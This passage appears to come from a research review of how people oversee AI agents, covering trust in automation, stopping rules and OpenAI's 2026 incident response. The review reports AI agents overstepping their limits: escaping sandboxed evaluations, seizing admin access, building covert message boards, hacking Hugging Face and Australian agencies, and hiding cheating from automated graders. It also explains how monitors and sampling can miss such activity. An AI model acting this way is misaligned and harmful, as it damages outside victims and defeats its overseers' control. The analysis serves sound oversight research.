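False alarms from the classifier also do less damage than false alarms sent to a user. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach, and the user doesn't have to respond. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. By then the classifier has blocked several actions, so the user has more reason to read the prompt.

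Wang and colleagues argue that people must remain involved because a request such as "fix this bug" leaves much unsaid, and even a perfect model lacks facts the user never gave it. They also warn that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the model that checks it. Limiting what the classifier reads reduces the risk of manipulation but doesn't supply the missing information. AmPermBench supports their point about ambiguity, since the classifier often couldn't determine which targets the user had meant.

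Their argument from industry practice has weakened. They said that no deployed system relied on an AI model alone to decide whether an action was safe, but Anthropic had already introduced auto mode in March. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow. People can still set limits and take over, but an AI model now makes most of the individual decisions they used to make through approval prompts.

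Knowing what they intended also helps users only if they compare it with what the agent proposes. The testers missed commands that were dangerous whatever the user had intended. But a user who sees "Cancel this job, which belongs to a colleague?" can easily answer from their own knowledge. This suggests using a classifier to catch clear dangers and asking people about matters that only they can settle, though none of these experiments tested that approach.

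*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, gives some support to asking less often. It compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. If reviewers tire and approve more automatically, sending them everything can be less safe than sending them a selection. This result depends on assumptions about fatigue and doesn't come from an experiment on people. The study also found only moderate agreement among reviewers who rated the risk of 125 actions (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so any choice of which actions to send will seem wrong to some of them.

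Anthropic advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems rather than rely on auto mode alone. Its study can't show how well people would do this, because the testers had no live system to protect and saw the dangerous command among many routine ones.

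## When do people stop relying on an AI system, and when do they return to it?

A person who refuses one of an agent's actions still has to decide whether to let the agent continue. People tend to take over when they trust a system less than they trust themselves to do its job, and they usually return gradually once it works well again. Neither kind of trust measures the chance that someone has compromised the system, so people can keep using a system after a serious sign of compromise or abandon a sound one after a trivial sign.

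### Trust, self-confidence and manual control

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and it doesn't always match trust. Someone can trust an assistant without relying on it, perhaps because giving it instructions would take longer than doing the job. They can also rely on an assistant they distrust because they have no time to do the work themselves.

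John Lee and Neville Moray used a simulated pasteurisation plant to study how trust in automation relates to reliance on it. Participants could leave the plant's controllers on automatic or run them by hand, and they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with the plant.

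In the first, the effect of a fault on trust was spread over several trials. Lee and See describe this effect as exponential, with the largest part coming immediately and the rest fading:

effect on trust n trials after a fault = D × rⁿ

Here D is the immediate drop in trust and r is the share of the effect that carries over from one trial to the next. If r were 0.5 and a brief fault lowered trust by four points, then two trials later trust would still be one point below its level before the fault.

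The second experiment found that trust alone didn't explain when people used the automation. They were more inclined to switch to manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low, and to stay with the automation when the reverse was true. A statistical model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in their use of the three controllers. The model also included each person's general leaning towards manual or automatic control, so these percentages don't reflect trust and self-confidence alone. The third experiment repeated the result with different faults.

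In the fourth, people more often checked the controllers they distrusted. An operator can therefore respond to doubt by watching more closely, without taking over.

Self-confidence helps explain why people react differently to the same error. Lee and See review a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. An experienced programmer may likewise drop a coding assistant after a mistake that a beginner would tolerate. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. In another study Lee and See review, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did.

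### When trust matches the system

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Too much trust can lead people to use a system for work it can't do, and too little can lead them to reject one that would help. Lee and See add that trust should have good resolution, meaning it changes noticeably when the system's ability changes, and that it should be specific to the part of the system and the moment in question.

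People can lose trust in one part of a system and still trust the rest. In Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, which used a simulated plant, a fault in one controller didn't reduce trust in others that worked independently. Participants based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed.

This makes sense for separate machines but could mislead the user of an AI agent. One language model may read the email, update the calendar and write the report, so an instruction hidden in an email can affect all three tasks. A user who stops trusting only the email summaries may still rely on calendar entries and reports that the same instruction has altered.

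Distrustful people don't necessarily judge an automated system more accurately. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. They suggest, as an idea for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the system can do.

### Errors that drive people away

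Earlier research reviewed in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that a failure usually reduces trust more than a success increases it. How people react to an error also depends on its timing, its predictability and whether anyone explains it, so its size alone is a poor guide.

An early failure can have a lasting effect on trust. Lee and See report that people trust a system less if it starts badly and improves than if it starts well and declines. One reason is that people who distrust a system stop using it, so they don't see it improve. This is a particular problem with automation that acts for its user. Someone can compare a navigation aid's advice with the road without following it, but they can't see how an agent would handle their email unless they let it try.

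In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), people completed three simulated drives in a car that could drive itself under some conditions. The automation failed either early or late in the third drive. Trust fell immediately but recovered fully over time. However, drivers in an experiment keep seeing the car operate, whereas someone who gives up on an AI assistant at home may never open it again.

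In the pasteurisation experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large, constant one, because operators could learn to allow for the constant fault. In another study, people kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Similarly, an office worker can work around an assistant that always gets dates in the wrong order, but not one that occasionally invents a meeting.

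*The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) describes an experiment by Mishler and Chen in which 122 drivers' trust fell significantly both when the car malfunctioned and when it asked them to take over. The paper also cites evidence that unexpected behaviour reduces trust less when a system explains its decisions. However, if an attacker controls the agent that writes the explanation, the explanation could lead users to keep trusting the system when they shouldn't.

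Lee and See found no single level of reliability at which people stop relying on a system. Some studies suggest that trust falls rapidly below a certain level of reliability, with estimates ranging from 60% to 90%.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

People may abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if the alternative is worse. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of this tendency, with 2,367 participants in total. Participants forecast how well business students had done, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Their errors were larger than those of a statistical model making the same forecasts, by 15% to 29% for the students and 90% to 97% for the states.

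In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned people to see the model's results, a person's results, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether to earn a bonus based on the accuracy of the model's forecasts or a human's. The human forecaster was the participant themselves in most of the studies and a stranger in Study 4.

The table uses the published tests to compare effect sizes between people who saw both sets of results and people who never saw the model's results. Effect sizes are given as φ, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Researchers often call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium.

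| Study | Choice | Drop in choosing the model (φ) | Counting only those who saw the model beat the human (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model or own forecasts of students | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 3a | Model or own forecasts of states | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 3b | Same as 3a, with more people | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 4 | Model or a stranger's forecasts of students | 0.23 | 0.15 |

In every study, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, but the effect was small when the model's advantage was large. In Study 3a, the result for people who had seen the model win could be due to chance. Many people still bet on the model after seeing its results. Among participants in Study 3b who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 55% of those who had seen its results bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

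The loss of confidence was partly reasonable. Before seeing any results, people in Study 3b expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. After seeing its forecasts, they expected about 15, which was still too high. Their mistake was choosing a human forecaster who was worse than the model. In Study 1, people who had seen the model's results and their own were about equally confident in both, yet most bet on themselves.

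An error on an easy task may damage trust more, because the person thinks they would have got it right. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* proposed that trust would fall further after a failure if the person could do the task alone. Study 2 by Dietvorst and colleagues is indirect evidence for this. When a forecast had to be only roughly right to earn a bonus, people were more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the model, although their confidence in the model hardly differed.

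A later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Most AI assistants let users edit the result, so the original experiments may overstate how readily people would abandon an assistant. Participants in those experiments also chose only once, and in Study 1 that choice covered all ten remaining forecasts, so the results can't show whether someone who dropped the model would have returned to it.

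In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had people delegate control of a simulated plant either to automation or to what they thought was another person. Trust fell quickly in both cases when performance declined, but people's trust was more closely related to how much they delegated when they thought they were working with a machine.

### Do people react differently to an attack?

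There are good reasons to expect people to react more strongly to an attack than to a fault. Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trust: how well a system performs, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. A broken sensor casts doubt mainly on performance. An attack can also mean that the system now serves someone else, which would give its user reason to doubt everything it does.

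Few experiments directly test whether people rely on an AI system differently after an attack than after a fault. The best design would show everyone the same failure, then tell some that an attacker caused it and others that it was a fault. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) came close in *Under pressure*, an experiment on automated driving, but they compared two different failures.

In a driving simulator, 37 people completed three 12-minute drives, with a paper word puzzle to do while the car drove itself. In one drive, the indicators didn't show on the screens when the car overtook. In another, a ransom message addressed to the driver by name appeared on the touchscreen and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect their data. The third drive had no failure. In all three drives, the car steered and braked normally and never prompted anyone to take over.

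| | Indicators failed silently | Ransom message |
|---|---|---|
| Took manual control | 6 of 32 | 9 of 33 |
| Went back to the puzzle | 32 drivers | 24 drivers |

The software lost some of the driving data, so neither total in the first row is 37. According to the abstract, drivers took over more often after the ransom message, but the difference of three people was not statistically significant, whereas the difference for the puzzle was. Average ratings of trust in the situation didn't differ significantly between the three drives, although people who took over reported less trust than those who didn't.

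Payre and colleagues can't say whether the attack itself made people more cautious, because a message with the driver's name on it is far easier to notice than a missing indicator light. Only one of the six people who took over after the silent failure reported noticing what was wrong. An equally prominent notice about a software update might also have kept drivers from working on their puzzle.

Most drivers left the car in control after both events. Their trust could have been well calibrated, since the driving was unaffected, or it could have been misplaced, since an attacker who has reached the touchscreen might also be able to reach the steering. Drivers could not tell from the screen whether the attacker could do so. Some participants wrongly believed that the failures had affected the automated driving.

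The earlier experiments on drones and AI agents don't settle whether people react differently to attacks than to ordinary faults, because neither included ordinary faults for comparison. The drone operators dealt with real attacks and false notices, and HAT-Lab's participants faced only attacks. People also can't react differently to an attack if they think it is a fault, as the student pilots showed.

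### Explanation, apology and repair

After a brief failure, trust usually falls and then recovers once the system works properly again. If the fault persists, trust keeps falling until people understand it and learn to work around it. Trust can recover very quickly when people see new evidence immediately. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) showed people 20 videos of automated driving, and their trust during a video with a failure differed sharply from their trust during the videos just before and after it. However, these people were watching a screen and had nothing at stake.

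Repairing a system may not fully restore trust in it. In the pasteurisation plant, operators' trust did not fully recover when the automation became reliable again. Lee and See suggest that operators who had switched to manual control had little chance to see it working. People may therefore need a trial in which they can watch the repaired system without depending on it.

Repair, explanation and apology each seem to address a different one of the three grounds for trust. A repair improves performance, an explanation helps people understand how the system works, and an apology mainly expresses good intentions. An apology from an AI assistant is weak evidence of any of these, because a model can apologise without any change to the system. An apology from the provider could mean more if it explained what had gone wrong. These points about apologies are predictions from the theory, as none of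 the experiments described here tested them. Research on trust between people gives some reason for caution, since Lee and See report that new rules and legal safeguards do little to restore trust once someone has violated shared values.

After an attack and a security fix, people who regain trust by watching the system succeed may return to it too early, because a clean record is weak evidence that the system can resist attacks. Evidence that the old attack and variations of it now fail would be more relevant.

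### When one odd output justifies stopping

Whether to stop depends on the chance of a compromise and on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 is compromised, and that an odd output appears in 50% of compromised sessions and 2% of healthy ones. These figures are invented, but they show how the decision works. After one odd output:

P(compromised | odd output) = (0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 2.4%

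The odd output makes a compromise about 24 times as likely, but the session is still probably healthy. In 100,000 sessions, about 2,048 would contain an odd output, and only 50 of those would be compromised. A user who always stopped would stop about 40 healthy sessions for each compromised one.

Stopping is the better choice when the loss it would be expected to prevent is greater than the expected cost of a needless stop:

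p × L > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (c + L)

Here p is the chance of a compromise, L is the loss from missing one and c is the cost of stopping a healthy session. If missing a compromise costs 100 times as much as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. A chance of 2.4% is well above that, so the user should stop. The answer changes with the costs:

| Cost of a missed compromise, relative to a needless stop | Stop if the chance is above | After one odd output |
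|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | Carry on |
| 40 times | 2.4% | About even |
| 100 times | 1.0% | Stop |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | Stop |

The first row might apply to someone comparing hotel prices, and the third or fourth to someone whose agent can pay suppliers. In the last row, the threshold roughly equals the chance of a compromise before anything odd has happened, so the user would do about as well not running the agent at all.

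The rate of attacks matters just as much. If only 1 session in 10,000 were compromised, the chance that a session with an odd output was compromised would be 0.25%, and stopping would make sense only if a missed compromise did at least about 400 times as much harm as a needless stop. Users rarely know this rate, and the general figure may not apply to staff at a company that an attacker has singled out.

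A second odd output in the same session would raise the chance of a compromise from 2.4% to about 38% if the two outputs were independent signs. But they may well have the same harmless cause. For example, an agent that misunderstands a request may produce several strange results, in which case the second would add little evidence.

The calculation also assumes that stopping prevents the whole loss. In the ShadowLeak example, the employee's data had leaked before the report appeared. If the loss would be 100 times as large as the loss from a needless stop, but stopping would prevent only 30% of it, the threshold for stopping rises to about 3.2%, and one odd output no longer justifies interrupting the work. Reporting the output could still help protect other people.

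Users can often check a suspicious output before deciding whether to stop. Suppose a needless stop is a loss of 1 unit and a missed compromise is a loss of 100. After one odd output, the expected loss is about 2.4 units from carrying on and about 0.98 from stopping. Suppose also that a check adds a loss of 0.1 units and never flags a healthy session as compromised. Checking first is then better than stopping immediately if the check reveals at least 64% of compromises. Looking up a suspicious fare on the airline's own website might meet that standard. Asking the agent whether its answer is correct probably wouldn't, because an attacker may control the reply.

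### When an attacker wants people to stop

An attacker may want people to stop relying on an AI system. In the ransomware experiment, one driver took control after the message appeared on a touchscreen and crashed about four seconds later, although the automated car was driving normally. The message caused the crash without any interference with the steering or brakes.

An attacker can also wear down a good stopping rule by making healthy sessions look odd. Suppose they raise the share of healthy sessions with an odd output from 2% to 20%, perhaps by sending a company's staff large numbers of emails that confuse an assistant without hijacking it. The chance that a session with an odd output is compromised falls from 2.4% to about 0.25%, and both responses to it are now expensive. With the same costs as before, this is what would happen over 100,000 sessions:

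| Response to an odd output | Cost when 2% of healthy sessions look odd | Cost when 20% do |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 6,998 | 24,980 |
| Never stop | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Staff who keep stopping work over odd outputs lose far more time than the attacks would have taken from them. It is sensible for them to learn to ignore these outputs, but they then miss the 50 compromised sessions they would otherwise have stopped. The pilots who switched off terrain warnings because of GPS interference faced a similar choice.

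The harm from stopping also depends on what people use instead. In the airline forecasts, people who stopped using the model relied on their own judgment, which had nearly twice the error. Staff who stop using a well-protected assistant may switch to a personal account with fewer safeguards, and an attacker who couldn't break into the assistant might find that account easier.

People can reduce these costs by withdrawing only part of their reliance. Suppose that removing an agent's permission to send messages costs a tenth as much as stopping the agent and prevents the same loss. Removing the permission is then worthwhile when the chance of compromise is above about 0.1%, so it is still worthwhile at 0.25%, even while the attacker is flooding the staff with false signs.

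## How have AI companies responded to warnings about their own agents?

OpenAI's staff noticed several warnings about its agents in 2026, but they let the agents carry on or fixed only the immediate problem, and the agents then broke into another company. Staff had investigated the alerts and traced them to the right source. The main gap was that the leaders who handled the most serious alert did not know what colleagues had already seen. OpenAI learned of another serious case about two months after it happened. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its own agents in the summer of 2026.

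OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of its servers, took passwords and other credentials, and copied four private collections of source code. They were supposed to be taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, in an environment without direct internet access, but they went to Hugging Face to look for the answers. Most public information about the decisions of OpenAI's staff comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

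### The signals that reached OpenAI's staff

The table shows which of an operator's steps, from noticing a sign to acting on it, held or failed for each signal.

| Date | What reached the staff | What held | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and the internet | Noticing, attribution | Interpretation, escalation |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Noticing, attribution | Action, and apparently escalation |
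| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Noticing, action on the immediate fault | Interpretation of the agents' behaviour |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in | Noticing | Attribution |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Every step | Speed |

The message board began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note asking other agents for it in an internal store of software packages. Other agents found the note and added their own. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent use the board and reach the internet when it wasn't allowed to. The team knew that an agent had broken a rule, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company didn't yet understand what this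 meant for its ability to contain the agents. The technical report doesn't record whom the team told or whether anyone considered stopping the run.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on detecting, triaging, investigating and reporting serious incidents, and CIO Dive covered its release on 28 May, two days after the first signal. However, the team had seen strange behaviour in a research experiment, with no known damage or outside victim, so it may not have looked like a serious incident.

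Responders investigated the 27 June alert more fully. They traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run didn't need to stop. They apparently didn't know that, the evening before, agents had gained administrator access to the package store and created accounts there. Responders seem to have discovered this only on 5 July.

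It is unclear why the staff let the run continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The staff may plausibly have thought the alert was benign, since a test of hacking skill is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. Alert fatigue is another possibility, though the report doesn't establish it as the cause. If the staff did think the test explained the scanning, they were only partly right, because ExploitGym gave the agents a reason to attack their assigned targets, and the package store wasn't one of them.

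The agents' heavy use of the package store made it crash late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found the unauthorised accounts and other signs of administrator-level control. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route they knew about and told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

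The response competently repaired a broken service, but the leaders responsible for it didn't know about the message board or realise why it mattered that the agents were communicating. Rebuilding the package store erased the board only as a side effect. Two groups of OpenAI employees, the internal team in May and the responders in June, had already seen the board in use, but the company failed to pass this information on to those leaders.

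Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, and had built a new message board by that afternoon. OpenAI's timeline records a hint of this on 6 July, before the evaluations resumed, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. It doesn't show whether anyone saw the attempts at the time.

### Who recognised the break-in first

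OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement, on 21 July, that Hugging Face's security team had already detected and stopped the activity by the time the two companies made contact. *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish news report from ETN, includes Hugging Face founder Thomas Wolf's account of how the team noticed. The team first saw a large number of simultaneous attempts to break in. Some were clumsy, but their number and unusual pattern soon suggested that this was not an ordinary human attack.

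The same activity probably stood out less at OpenAI, where many agents normally work at once. Hugging Face also had a simpler question to answer, because nobody had given the agents permission to be on its servers. It didn't have to decide whether they were doing their job in an odd way.

Working out what the intruders had done was harder, because the commercial AI models that Hugging Face tried first refused to analyse the attack. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. According to SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, a Czech news report, the team then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. It ran the model on its own machines to go through a record of more than 17,000 events.

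OpenAI's report lists no alert between the restart of the evaluations and 19 July, so there was a gap in detection during the break-in. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, asking whether its own data were affected, so it evidently saw itself as a possible victim. Other people also run AI agents, so the announcement alone didn't show that OpenAI's were involved. Someone who knew what had happened in May, June and early July would have had much more reason to ask whether the agents were OpenAI's own.

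At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and created another administrator account. Responders deleted that account early the next morning.

The alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders linked the agents to the attack on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. Each company had evidence the other needed, and comparing it confirmed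 the link, which OpenAI had not considered three days earlier.

OpenAI said in its 21 July statement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The August report supports a narrower claim, that OpenAI's staff discovered related activity on their own network and then learned that it led to a break-in Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

### What the critics say, and the risk of hindsight

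OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and writes in its post of the same day that they "should have" done so. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The Next Web's headline *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* overstates what OpenAI admitted. OpenAI responded on 5 July, six days before the break-in, and the agents found another way out, so an earlier response would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. To prevent it, staff would probably have had to keep the agents switched off until they understood why the agents kept looking for a way out.

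Some OpenAI employees had apparently raised the underlying problem months before the Hugging Face incident. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, reproduces the opening of a New York Times report on this in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). According to the report, two employees emailed top executives because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but its source for the claim that OpenAI added no new safeguards is the two employees, whom it didn't name.

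In this case, people noticed a problem, interpreted it correctly and escalated it to the top, but the company's response failed. They had warned about a missing safeguard, not an agent that had already misbehaved. They seem to have been right, since OpenAI later acknowledged that its software for monitoring models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations that led to the break-in.

That software might have found plain evidence. One agent that came across the message board called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" in its reasoning and refused to join in. Some agents tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders. The staff failed to stop the agents, although OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that investigated the incident, also found that the agents put less effort into avoiding humans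 than into evading automated checks, according to The Next Web.

Readers can easily judge the responders too harshly, however, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The person on call saw the alert of 27 June among other work, not in a short list of signs that preceded a famous break-in, as readers see it today. OpenAI's report also doesn't include how many similar alerts were harmless. The decision to continue would look much more reasonable if hacking tests set off dozens of harmless alerts like this every month than if this was the only one.

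Some of the criticism holds regardless of the outcome. The internet access in May was against the rules, and by 5 July responders had confirmed that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. A longer pause would have been justified even if they thought a disaster unlikely. Under the earlier rule for stopping a suspicious session, a chance of about 2% would be enough if a break-in did 50 times as much harm as a needless pause. Hugging Face suffered part of the harm, and a company that counts only its own losses would set that threshold too high.

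The on-call staff also worked with a system that other people had designed. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) describes the incident as an operational security failure. OpenAI kept its agents apart from one another but let all of them reach a shared service with network access. Horatau points out that web browser engineers assume an attacker will eventually break out of any isolated environment, and prepare for it. On this view, concentrating on what one person decided on 27 June is a mistake, because a safe design would not have depended on that decision.

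### Break-ins that came to light months later

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, revealed that models had accessed real organisations' systems during evaluations. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in evaluations going back to April. The fact that Anthropic disclosed the breaches doesn't establish whether its own staff or one of the three organisations noticed them first.

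Staff can find this kind of breach hard to recognise because a successful attack is a good result in a hacking test. An engineer who reads that an agent got into its target will see nothing wrong unless they also check that the target was simulated. As with the June alert at OpenAI, staff expect the behaviour and can tell that something has gone wrong only from where it happened.

The incident in Australia happened during a harmless task, not a hacking test. During training in June, OpenAI asked an experimental model how much public money the state of Victoria spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. SMARTmania reports that the model couldn't find the figures, so it gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, part of Australia's public health insurance system. It ran commands there and downloaded internal files and login details. OpenAI says the model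 didn't reach patients' records.

OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September. It appears to have noticed before the Australian authorities did, since it apologised on 28 September for not sharing its first findings with them sooner. It is less certain how OpenAI noticed, but that summer it was searching the records of past training and evaluation runs for misbehaviour, and it could well have found the case that way. If so, nobody was watching for this behaviour when it happened, and the evidence went unnoticed in OpenAI's records for about two months.

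The delay after August was a separate failure. OpenAI took at least ten days, and perhaps nearly six weeks, to pass on what it knew. An agency that doesn't know about a break-in can't replace stolen login details or search its own records for further damage. OpenAI was still finding out how far the problem went on 4 October, when it added the National Parks and Wildlife Service of New South Wales to its list of affected Australian institutions, bringing the total to five.

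Outsiders depended on OpenAI to tell them about the Medicare case, whereas Hugging Face detected its intruders itself and announced the break-in before OpenAI knew it was involved. A large technology company with a security team may be able to detect a break-in itself, but a small public body that publishes statistics is less likely to, so it has more need of prompt warnings from the company that runs the agent. Legal duties to report may not help, because the European Union's rules may not cover a model that a company never put on the market, according to The Next Web.

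### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's August report sets out a plan to address both the missing monitoring and the weak escalation. The company promised to extend its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software examines a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.

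Under the plan, OpenAI also expects the people who receive a page to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This reverses the default from June, when staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

The rule might have changed the decision of 27 June, depending on what "false positive" means. On a strict reading, the responders would have had to pause the run because the scanning was real. But some analysts also count alerts about real but harmless activity as false positives, and a responder who did so could still have let the run continue. OpenAI's planned list of triggers is meant to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which could remove the ambiguity. It covers attempts to get round boundaries and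 unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which staff had seen by the end of June.

OpenAI also said it would specify which teams must take part in a response, and who may pause an activity, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. Restart approval is important because the evaluations restarted on 7 July without a full account of what the agents had done. OpenAI also promised a tool to find and halt evaluations across the whole company. In July, it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the break-in by the 23rd, then found another version still running on the 29th.

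Parts of this approach already existed. In a July post about an earlier internal case, OpenAI described a monitor that watches an agent's whole course of action and can pause the session. The monitor then prompts the user to look more closely, and the user can resume the work if the alarm was false. But OpenAI had not extended its monitoring to the evaluations where agents were most likely to attack something.

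By the end of October, OpenAI had put much of the new monitoring in place. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers, and a Spanish-language news report, Diario TI's *OpenAI*, gives the details. Classifiers that need little computing first look for worrying patterns inside the model. A reviewing model then examines what they flag, and an investigating agent can read the full history of a case. For sensitive work, another automated check compares that history with network records before the system decides whether to alert a person. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, the monitoring covers every evaluation and every training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed during development, according to eWeek.

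Since the classifiers may miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to the reviewing model. The chance that at least one of n unflagged pieces of misbehaviour reaches the reviewer is:

P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

A single act has a 5% chance of being sampled. If the random choices are independent, the chance that at least one act is sampled is about 51% for 14 acts and about 90% for 45. Sampling is therefore a reasonable safeguard against long campaigns like the one in July but a weak one against a single harmful act. It also helps only if the reviewer recognises a harmful act when it receives one.

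OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that OpenAI ran this test itself and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI had also used what it learned from studying the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this behaviour in past runs. If the monitors in the replay had these improvements, the result is weak evidence of how they would handle a new kind of misbehaviour.

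The replay also can't show how people would have responded to the alert. In June, they had an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue.

A real incident in September is better evidence. During training, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. This time, staff understood what the alert meant and acted on unauthorised internet access alone, which had not been enough to stop the agents in May.

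The September response came only two months after the break-in, when everyone at OpenAI had reason to take such an alert seriously. Research on complacency suggests that a noticeable failure makes people more careful only for a while. A harder test of the 30-minute rule would be a severe alert at three in the morning, after a year of alerts that all proved harmless.

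## What improves recognition and response?

Of the measures researchers have tried with AI agents, giving operators evidence they can check quickly has most clearly improved their decisions. Test threats and practice with failures also help people notice rare problems, but most of the research showing this used visual searches and control-room simulations. The evidence for stopping rules, rehearsals and automatic shutdown comes mainly from incidents like the one at OpenAI, because these measures are hard to study in a laboratory.

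### Planting threats for people to find

Airport screeners almost never see a bomb, so many countries require a system that shows them fake ones. The system, called Threat Image Projection, adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who flags it learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take extra training.

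*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports four experiments on whether such tests also help people find real targets. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. For about half the students, the researchers mixed in 50 test displays that all contained a T, and afterwards showed the students where it was. This raised the share of all displays with a T to 25%. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without the tests, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The other students had their test displays in a single block, half of them with a T, and improved by about as much.

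However, the benefit was narrow. When students had to find both Ts and Os, they improved more on the letter that appeared more often in the tests. Eye tracking suggested that the tests drew people's eyes towards similar shapes, without making them search more of the display or accept weaker evidence. A company that plants fake invoices with altered bank details may therefore teach its staff to spot altered bank details but little else that an attacker might try.

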